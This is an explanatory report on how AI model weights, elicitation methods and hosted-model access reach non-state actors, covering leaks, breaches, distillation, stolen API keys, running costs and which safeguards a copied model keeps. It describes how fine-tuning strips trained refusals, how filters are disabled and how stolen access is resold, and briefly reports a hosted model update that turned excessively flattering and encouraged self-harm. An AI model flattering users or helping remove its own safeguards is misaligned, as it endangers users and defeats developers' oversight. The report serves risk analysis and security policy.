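# Misuse and accident risks when AI model weights or elicitation methods reach non-state actors

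## What model weights and elicitation methods are, and who might misuse them

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training to get the best performance a trained model can give on a task. Some of the most capable models can help with hacking or dangerous biology as well as ordinary work, so it matters who has their weights and who knows how to get the best out of them. Non-state actors are people or groups not acting for a government, such as lone attackers, criminal gangs, terrorist groups and hobbyists. Some of them would do harm on purpose and others by mistake.

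Many capable models are already free to download because their developers have published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates that the best of these open-weight models trail the leading proprietary models by only 6 to 12 months. Stolen, leaked and published weights raise many of the same questions, because a working copy runs the same way however someone got it.

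### Why a copy of the weights is enough

A language model converts a prompt into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into the next fragment of text, repeating this until the answer is finished. The weights are numbers used in these calculations that stay fixed while the model generates text. During training, a program sets the weights by comparing the model's outputs with an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes weights as the numerical values that the model has learned.

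Nearly all the expense of building a model goes into finding the values of its weights. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs for two leading models of the time: $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished file avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research behind it. According to RAND, they would then need only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

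A copy of the weights is a complete copy of the model's abilities, but it does not include the search tools, filters, account checks and staff behind a chatbot on a company's website. Not everyone who has the weights can use them. Running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They think this concentrates misuse of the most capable of these models among well-resourced actors.

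### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Most people who use a leading model never have a copy of its weights. They type into a web page, or their software sends requests through an interface called an API, and the developer's computers return the answer. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts and change the model at any time.

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped distributing the file.

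Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open weights apart:

- Broader access. A developer may limit who can download a model, but such limits are hard to enforce, and the weights may become public in effect.
- Greater customisation. Holders can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples or tasks), compress it or cut parts out of it.
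- Local use. Holders can run and adapt the model on their own machines, and no data goes to the developer.
- No recall. The developer can close the official download page, but people can still pass copies to one another.
- No monitoring. By default the developer does not see what anyone asks the model to do.

Several of these are also reasons to want open weights. A hospital, for instance, can use a local model without sending patient records to an outside firm. Open and hosted models also differ less sharply than the list suggests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies which rent out access to open models know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. They also note that customers who fine-tune a hosted model can weaken its safeguards too. A thief who steals the weights and keeps them private gains everything on the list except the broader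 access, which follows only if the thief passes them on.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. A hosted model can have several: training that makes it refuse, filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and monitoring of accounts. Filters are separate software, and Casper and colleagues observe that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them. The developer's account monitoring doesn't cover copies run elsewhere. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and malicious fine-tuning, which means further training to remove refusals or make a model better at harmful tasks, can undo those too.

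### Elicitation

Someone who has a model may not be getting the best performance from it. A small model asked to multiply 47 by 386 and give only the answer may well get it wrong. If told to work in steps, the same model, with its weights unchanged, can write that 40 × 386 is 15,440 and 7 × 386 is 2,702, then add the two to get the correct answer, 18,142. A tester who allowed only the short answer would have wrongly concluded that the model could not multiply.

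The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this technique chain of thought. Another technique is to build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop so that it can act as an agent on long tasks. The report's simplest example is a calculator the model can use for mathematics. Fine-tuning also counts as elicitation, though the term fits loosely, since further training can add skill as well as reveal it.

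Safety evaluators deliberately elicit a model's capabilities to learn, before release, what a determined user could do with it. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning. Ordinary tests, which only ask the model questions and read the answers, give a lower bound on its capabilities.

Whatever evaluators learn this way would work for other people too, and know-how is easier to steal than a file of several terabytes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), counts prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning techniques among a developer's secrets, and notes that some of them can be conveyed in a few sentences of conversation. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen technique is useless without a model to apply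 it to, though it may also work on later models. Many training secrets are of little use without a large computing budget and skilled engineers, but that limit mostly doesn't apply to elicitation methods. The RAND study judges them cheap enough that small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen a model that anyone can download.

Someone can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights or elicitation methods, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation.

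### Misuse, accidents, uplift and marginal risk

Misuse is harm that the person operating the model intends, and an accident is harm that the operator does not intend. The same altered model can be involved in both. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning a model on harmless documents can unintentionally weaken its refusals. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a downloaded model this way, it would be an accident if the model then gave a user dangerous advice that neither of them wanted, but misuse if a fraudster found the model and used it for fraud. Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models, because the developer of a hosted model can update it for every user at once, while a fix to an open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it.

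Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Researchers measure it by setting two groups the same task and giving one group a model and the other, for example, only a search engine. If 30 per cent of the group with the model succeed and 20 per cent of the other group do, the uplift is 10 percentage points.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release or leak adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. People often run the two ideas together, but they can come apart. A model might give a novice a great deal of uplift over a search engine, and yet its leak might add little marginal risk, because an equally able model was already free to download. NTIA sets out three conditions for calling a risk of published weights marginal:

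- the risk is greater with published weights than with a model whose weights stay private;
- it is greater than the risk from search engines, other technology and lesser AI models;
- it goes beyond the risk from weights already in circulation.

NTIA adds a caution that is easy to lose: the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

### The actors and what they can do

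The four kinds of non-state actor differ in aims and means. Criminal gangs want money and can buy or rent what they lack. Terrorist groups want to harm or frighten, usually on small budgets. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws on a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Some groups have spent far more. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo in 1995, spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. Lone individuals range from people with a grievance and no relevant knowledge to trained scientists. Hobbyists mostly mean no harm, but they can cause accidents, and other people can download the altered models they publish.

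Tse and colleagues sort actors by skill instead. Ordinary users don't modify models themselves and rely on tools that others have made. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single server with public software. Professional teams can rework a model thoroughly, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the model developer's. Once one capable team strips a model's safeguards and posts the result, ordinary users only need to download it, so a novice's skill is a poor guide to what they might run.

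The best-known ranking of attackers, from RAND, describes five tiers of "operational capacity" for stealing an AI developer's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions, and the table gives the main terms.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
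| 2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access instead | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
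| 4 | 100 specialists from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Many leading state-backed groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each tier includes the capabilities of those below it, and almost all non-state actors fall in the first three. The tiers classify operations rather than organisations, so a careless mass attack by a skilled gang counts as tier 1. RAND groups insiders with tier 3 gangs, although insiders need far less money and skill, because defending against either takes about the same investment.

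Someone's skill at stealing a model is a poor guide to what they would do with it. According to Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, the actors likely to gain most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are low- to medium-resourced and unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's tier 3. They would need someone else to steal or publish the weights.

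Developers give patchy descriptions of who might misuse their models. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described none. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their weights, have mostly not made such disclosures, though they have the least control over their models after release.

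Zhang addresses this by scoring an actor on six attributes separately. The table lists the tiers from lowest to highest and applies them to two invented actors, a lone novice and an established ransomware gang (ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

| Attribute | Zhang's tiers | Lone novice | Ransomware gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Basic (prompts through existing interfaces); intermediate (runs own model); advanced (builds systems around it); expert (alters weights); pioneer (extends what is possible) | Basic | Advanced |
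| Prior knowledge of the harmful field | Uninformed; aware; educated; skilled; authoritative | Uninformed | Skilled |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed (1 to 4 people); group (4 to 12); specialised (12 to 30); structured (30 to 100); institutional (100 or more) | Siloed | Structured |
| Operational infrastructure | General (public resources); privileged (restricted access); dedicated (self-controlled); extensive (large-scale facilities) | General | Dedicated |
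| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; above | Under $1,000 | $1 million to $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; longer | A week to a month | Over six months |

The novice lacks nearly everything, so a model would help mainly by supplying knowledge, and the refusals and filters of a hosted service are a direct obstacle. The gang already has the expertise it needs and would use a model to work faster and save labour. It also has the people and equipment to run its own copy.

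Real actors are seldom so uniform, which is the argument for six scores instead of one. Zhang gives two examples. The first is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who acts alone over several months, with a shared university laboratory and under $1,000. The second is a gang of five with better equipment and up to $1 million, but little knowledge of its targets and a timescale of days. "Moderately capable" would describe either, but the microbiologist needs help with planning and logistics, while the gang needs facts about its targets. For the microbiologist threat, Zhang would therefore test a model on planning tasks with trained scientists.

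The scale is still rough. Zhang rates the microbiologist "intermediate" with AI, the tier for people who run their own models, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots. Zhang also scores the gang "advanced" but describes it as "intermediate", and places its rented infrastructure in the tier for equipment that actors control themselves. If the scale's designer can misplace both examples by a tier, two evaluators could easily place the same actor differently. The time tiers for physical attacks are also based on limited data, since only 272 of 1,360 American terrorism cases recorded how long the planning took. Half of those 272 plots took about three months or less, and a quarter took more than nine months.

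## How weights and access reach people outside the developer

Most people who might misuse a powerful closed model could not steal it themselves, but they may not have to. People with permission to hold model weights have passed them on, and criminals have broken into companies that store them. Outsiders have also obtained keys to hosted models, and other developers have trained some of a closed model's abilities into open-weight models.

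### Recipients who pass the files on

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for a copy under a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided case by case. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The four models totalled about 235 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

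Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies of the weights or linked to them, but it could not remove copies from people's own machines. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive asking how the company had weighed the risk of misuse before the release. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

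Vetting applicants is a weak defence when every successful applicant gets a complete copy, because a single leak is enough to defeat it. Suppose each recipient has one chance in a thousand of leaking the files, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1 per cent with ten recipients and about 63 per cent with a thousand.

Models shared with only a few customers can also leak. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-weight model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2, and the leaked copy was quantised, meaning compressed by storing each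 weight less precisely. Mensch said it also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy. Mistral left the upload in place. A watermark may deter a customer's employee who fears being caught, but it doesn't recover files that have already leaked.

Both models are weak by today's standards, so the two cases provide little evidence about how much harm a leak of a current model would do. They do show that a leak is easy once an outsider has a legitimate copy, since nobody had to defeat Meta's or Mistral's security.

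### Criminals who break into a company that stores weights

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for other businesses and gives them tools to train their own versions. It has more than 10,000 customers, and its valuation reached $17.5 billion in July 2026. An intruder who gets into a company like this may find many firms' models without attacking any of those firms.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the incident from Fireworks' two bulletins and its customers' notices. On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had read settings from customers' evaluation jobs, including keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks started containing the breach that day, but on 7 October someone used the compromised credentials to read Uber's data, including drivers' licence details. Fireworks warned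 Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection.

In a second intrusion, on 23 October, attackers breached an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used that access to reach the machines and run their own job. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

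Fireworks said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets. On 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it corrected this and reported that the early October breach had affected secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Fireworks took a month to establish this, even though it was investigating.

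The company blamed a financially motivated criminal group. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, connects the breaches to a wider wave of attacks in which gangs steal access to models and resell it. The attackers may therefore have been after access and taken the weights incidentally. Accounts differ on whether Fireworks said who carried out the second intrusion. David reports that the company linked the whole episode to the same group, while Claims Journal says it gave no information about who was responsible for the second intrusion. No group had claimed the theft by mid-November, according to Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*.

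It also isn't clear how the attackers first got the credentials, whose models they reached, how capable those models were or whether anyone has passed them on. Stan writes that the attackers took the weights, but David writes only that they reached them. "Incomplete" could mean checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, or files with pieces missing. A late checkpoint may work almost as well as the finished model, whereas a model that lacks several layers won't run properly without repair. Since Fireworks' business is open-weight models, the customers had probably adapted models that anyone could already download. If so, the attackers gained some companies' private training, and possibly some private data, but not models much more capable than the public ones.

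### Outsiders who use a model without copying it

In April 2026 Anthropic received a tip that outsiders were using models they weren't supposed to have. The outsiders were contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose workers write and grade the examples that developers use in training. According to Anthropic's account in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password-like code that lets software send requests to a hosted model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, which it had not released to the general public.

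The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could use it to reach Mythos Preview, a stronger model than the public had. During that time the model ran without one of its main safeguards, the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers about biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights, customer data or anything from the company's core networks.

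Anthropic could end this access because the model was still on computers it controlled. But a user can ask many questions in two weeks and keep the answers after the key stops working. The contractors were already inside the supply chain, and this was not the only failure there. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. An attacker who wants a model without safeguards might have more success looking for such a gap than trying to steal the weights.

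### Distillation into open-weight models

Distillation can move abilities from a closed model into an open one without anyone copying a file. It began as an ordinary way to improve small models. A developer runs a large "teacher" model on many inputs and trains a smaller "student" to give the same outputs. If the teacher gives "cat" a 70 per cent probability of being the next word, "dog" 20 and "fox" 10, training adjusts the student's weights until the student gives similar probabilities. These probabilities carry more information than the single word "cat" because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right.

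An outsider using a hosted model usually sees only its text and not the probabilities, but the text is enough to train another model to imitate it. The outsider sends the hosted model a large number of questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes the other model on them. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford did this with the smallest LLaMA model and 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. The resulting model, Alpaca, did about as well as the OpenAI model when the researchers compared the two models' answers to everyday requests.

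Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley showed later that year that such comparisons make the student look better than it is. Their imitation models picked up the teacher's confident style, and human graders liked the answers, but the models improved little on tasks that the copied examples didn't cover. To copy broad abilities, an imitator needs broad data and a student that is already fairly strong. Developers have since shown that distillation can do much more than copy style. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, mostly step-by-step solutions produced with its own reasoning model, R1. One student with only 7 billion weights solved 55.5 per cent of the problems on a hard American mathematics contest. DeepSeek published the students' weights.

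DeepSeek owned that teacher model, but the dispute is about people who distil someone else's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes growing concern among American companies and officials that foreign competitors are using the technique to train cheaper alternatives. China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

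That dispute is mostly between companies and between states. It also affects what criminals and hobbyists can do, because DeepSeek, MiniMax and others publish their weights. A gang does not need to run 24,000 accounts to copy a model's abilities if a developer has already done so and put the result online. Safeguards do not automatically transfer from the teacher model to the student along with those abilities, so the student's developer has to add its own.

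Unlike theft of the weights, distillation copies only what shows up in the teacher's outputs, so a filter that blocks detailed answers about pathogens also keeps them out of the student's training data. General skills such as programming, planning and using tools are much harder to hold back, because paying customers want them. A distilled model is therefore more likely to inherit its teacher's skill at writing software, which someone could use for hacking, than specific knowledge that the teacher's developer has kept behind a filter.

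Developers can look for and close accounts that ask suspiciously many or suspiciously systematic questions. Martindale reports that such direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that buying conversations from third parties is harder to deal with. The buyer never sends the model a question, because it has already answered an ordinary customer. Stolen records would serve the same purpose. According to David, the coding company Cursor said a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of coding-agent traces, which are step-by-step records of a model at work. Such traces could make good training material, though there is no sign the thieves used them that way.

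### What developers' security can stop

RAND's 2024 study on protecting model weights sets out five security levels, which match its five tiers of attacker. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can probably stop skilled professionals who are looking for an easy target. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of leading state agencies, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND counted 38 distinct ways to obtain weights, from bribing staff to attacking the hardware supply chain. A developer's level depends on its defences against all of them, so excellent encryption does little good if an employee with full access can be bribed.

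Model weights are large files, so a developer that limits outgoing traffic from the machines holding them has longer to notice a theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits on outgoing traffic.

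The latest public assessment comes from a Financial Times story of 4 December 2026, summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. But in its own August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It said that no leading developer was yet secure enough against them.

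Most coverage has treated the story as a warning about China, but it also concerns criminals. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that the companies' defences may be effective against criminals and other non-state attackers. If Rosen is right, though, the two companies have not fully reached the security level designed to stop well-organised gangs. Mehta reports that Rosen thinks improvement would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the companies' research, which helps explain why they haven't simply adopted them.

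RAND's tiers, which assign ten professionals to a tier 3 operation, may also underrate small groups that have AI to help them. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026), which is further than the tiers would lead one to expect three people to get. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws and report them (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Breaking into a company is still far from copying the weights of its best model, which may sit behind several further layers of defence.

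As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading laboratory's full weights is publicly known. The closest case is the leak of LLaMA, whose weights Meta had given to approved researchers. The leak broke the terms of access but involved no known break-in. The lack of a public case is some evidence that criminals have not stolen such weights, since they tend to advertise what they want to sell. It is much weaker evidence that spies have not, since they would want to keep a theft secret and the laboratory might not know about it.

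### A capable thief and a less capable user

Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to be able to steal it, which is a reason to worry less. A state with its own weapons scientists could steal the weights but has less to learn from them. The February 2025 version of DeepMind's safety policy therefore recommended security at about RAND's level 2 for models that could help with such weapons. It recommended level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, because states and rival companies would want those models for themselves.

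A capable gang, an insider or a state could steal the weights, and a much less capable person could then buy or download them, so the argument holds only if the thief and the user are the same person. Suppose, for illustration, that a lone novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing a certain model in a given year, that some capable group has a 5 per cent chance of stealing it, and that one such theft in five ends with the weights being made public. The novice's chance of getting the model through a public leak is then 1 per cent, a hundred times the chance of stealing it directly. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a policy that addresses only theft by the eventual user may leave out most of the risk.

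The likelihood of the second step depends a great deal on who the thief is. A gang that wants steady income has reason to keep the weights to itself, because once it sells a copy the buyer can sell more, and the price will soon collapse. Renting out access to the model would bring in money for longer, though novices could be among the renters. Many ransomware gangs, by contrast, threaten to publish stolen files, and the threat is worth little unless they sometimes do it. In February 2021 a gang stole source code from the Polish games company CD Projekt, which refused to pay. The thieves put the files up for auction, and by June the company was warning that its internal data was circulating online. Model weights would be far larger, but a gang could treat them in much the same way.

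Insiders already have the access that outsiders have to obtain, and their motives vary more. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, began uploading confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022. He eventually took more than a thousand, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding hoped to profit from the files, so he had good reason not to publish them. Whoever leaked LLaMA asked for no money, and an insider who believes that AI should be free to all, or who has a grudge against an employer, might also upload weights without seeking payment.

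States are the most likely to succeed at stealing model weights and probably the least likely to share them on purpose. A state that gives a dangerous model to outsiders loses its advantage and may become a target itself. But states sometimes lose control of dangerous tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools taken from the NSA, one of the best-defended organisations in the world. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A month later the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed another state, North Korea, for WannaCry, but ordinary criminals also used EternalBlue to install software that mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

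EternalBlue is an imperfect precedent for leaked model weights. It was small and ready to use, while a large model needs expensive hardware. Microsoft had also issued a fix before the leak, so people who installed it were safe, but there is no fix for knowledge that a model can supply to anyone who asks. A leak of stolen weights may also be less dangerous if the thief has kept them private for a year, because open-weight models may have caught up by then.

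These are reasons to put the chance of the second step well below certainty, but DeepMind's argument still doesn't justify lighter security. The level of security needed depends on the most capable thief who might let the weights spread, which could be a ransomware gang or a disgruntled employee. RAND puts both in its third tier, above the attackers that level 2 is designed to stop.

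## Running a copied model and removing its safeguards

To run a copied model, someone must load its weights onto a large enough machine, with software written for that model's design. This is fairly easy with an open-weight model, because the developer publishes a description of the design along with the weights, and free serving software uses that description to run the model. Someone who has stolen only the weights of a closed model can work out much of its design from the sizes of the blocks of numbers in the file. But a private model may contain parts that no public software supports, and the thief would have to write that code, though an insider could take it along with the weights.

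### The hardware and its cost

Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in 2025, has roughly a trillion weights. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, a model of that size is about 500 gigabytes and takes about 11 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second.

To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do its arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a standard server holds eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The 4-bit version of the model fills less than half of that. An 8-bit version would fit with little memory to spare, and a 16-bit version would need at least two servers.

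Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can draw about 10 kilowatts, far more than a household socket supplies, but few people would need to buy one because they can rent. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes a price of $5 an hour for one H200. That is a round figure, and real prices vary with the provider and the contract, but it puts the whole eight-GPU server at $40 an hour, $960 a day or about $29,000 a month. A lone attacker with $1,000 could afford 25 hours. A budget of $50,000, which is more than the cost of nearly all of the forty European terrorist plots mentioned earlier, would last about seven weeks, and a gang with $1 million could keep the server for almost three years. Renting leaves payment records with a cloud company, which should worry someone running stolen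 weights more than someone running a public model.

The number of agents the server can run depends mostly on how much memory is left after loading the weights and the serving software. For each agent, the server stores a working record of the text so far, so that it doesn't have to reprocess it all for each new word. According to DeepSeek's published figures, this record takes about 70 kilobytes per token for its V3 model and 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has an older design. Suppose each agent is on a long task with 100,000 tokens of text, and 560 gigabytes of memory remain. The server could then hold about 80 agents, at 50 cents an hour each, if the model's record were as small as V3's, or about 10, at $4 an hour each, if it were as large as Llama's.

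The agents also share the server's speed. If it produced 2,000 tokens a second in total, each of 80 agents would get 25 a second, several times faster than most people read. Agents spend part of their time waiting for other programs to finish, so a well-run server could probably handle more than 80.

These costs only partly support Tse and colleagues' view that misuse of the largest open-weight models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Many individuals can afford to rent one server for a few days, and running a public model on it takes ordinary server administration skills. Fine-tuning the same model is harder. Training software may have to store several extra numbers for every weight it changes, so a full fine-tune would need several linked servers and someone who knows how to use them.

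### Smaller copies and what they lose

Quantisation, the kind of compression used on the leaked Mistral model, can cut these costs. Reducing a weight from 16 bits to 4 lowers the number of values it can take from 65,536 to 16. The software divides the weights into small groups, chooses a scale for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest level on that scale. If the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. Rounding introduces small errors, but many of them cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products.

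Compression often reduces a model's quality only slightly. In 2024 Eldar Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 tests on compressed versions of Llama 3.1 and found that 8-bit versions lost little or nothing and that good 4-bit versions came close. Some developers now publish their models at about 4 bits. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss-120b, which therefore fits on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator. Running it costs less than $100 a day at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for such a chip. Quality usually falls quickly below 4 bits, since a 2-bit weight has only four possible values.

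Distillation shrinks a model much further and loses more of its ability. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, and the smaller student described earlier has 7 billion. At 4 bits per weight, the student takes up 3.5 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. It solved 55.5 per cent of the problems on the mathematics contest, against 79.8 per cent for R1, and 37.6 per cent on a programming test, against 65.9 per cent. Small models can also store fewer rare facts. A person with little money can therefore run a weaker model privately at home or a stronger one on a machine rented by the hour.

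### Buying stolen access instead

Criminals who want a strong model for a few weeks may not need weights or a server, because they can take over a company's paid access to hosted models. This is called "LLMjacking" (LLM stands for large language model). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated. According to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026), the victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies on three continents. Some of the thieves found working credentials in public code repositories. In several cases they switched on AI services that the victim had never used.

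The thieves used the models themselves or sold access through gateways that pooled stolen keys. One seller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a single victim with almost $1 million in charges. The seller would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover that bill, so the business works only because someone else pays it. The buyer's $60 is about 1/500 of the monthly rent on the server described above.

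In some incidents, the charges passed $100,000 in a single day, according to a Google finding quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Sugue reports one case of more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. The security company CrowdStrike described a faster case, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, according to Shivam (2026) in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*.

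The trade is also well organised. Google's investigators saw some criminals specialise in breaking in and others in reselling access. Researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, from a campaign that looked for exposed AI systems and sold access to them (Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*).

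Stolen access is cheaper than running a copied model, takes less skill, and can include the newest closed models. However, the model's refusals and any provider filters still apply, and the access ends when the victim notices the bill. Google recommends spending caps and limits on each key, which would end the access sooner. A copied model may be a generation behind, but nobody can watch it or switch it off. A criminal who wants help with ordinary programming or translation has little reason to pay for a server, because hosted models already provide that help. A copy makes more sense for someone whose requests a hosted model would refuse or report.

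Google's investigators found thieves using victims' cloud accounts to rent accelerators, according to Muncaster. A gang with copied weights could run the model on those machines at the victim's expense, and a charge of $40 an hour would be easy to miss on a large company's bill.

### Which safeguards a copy keeps

The table shows what happens to each of a hosted model's safeguards when someone runs a copy elsewhere.

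| Safeguard | Where it is | In a copied model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, account monitoring, usage limits | The developer's servers | Absent |
| Filters on questions and answers | Separate software | Absent unless the holder installs them |
| Labels that mark output as made by AI | Usually the software that produces the output | Absent, or removable |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Present until someone trains them away |
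| Knowledge suppressed after training | The weights | Hidden, but usually recoverable with a little training |
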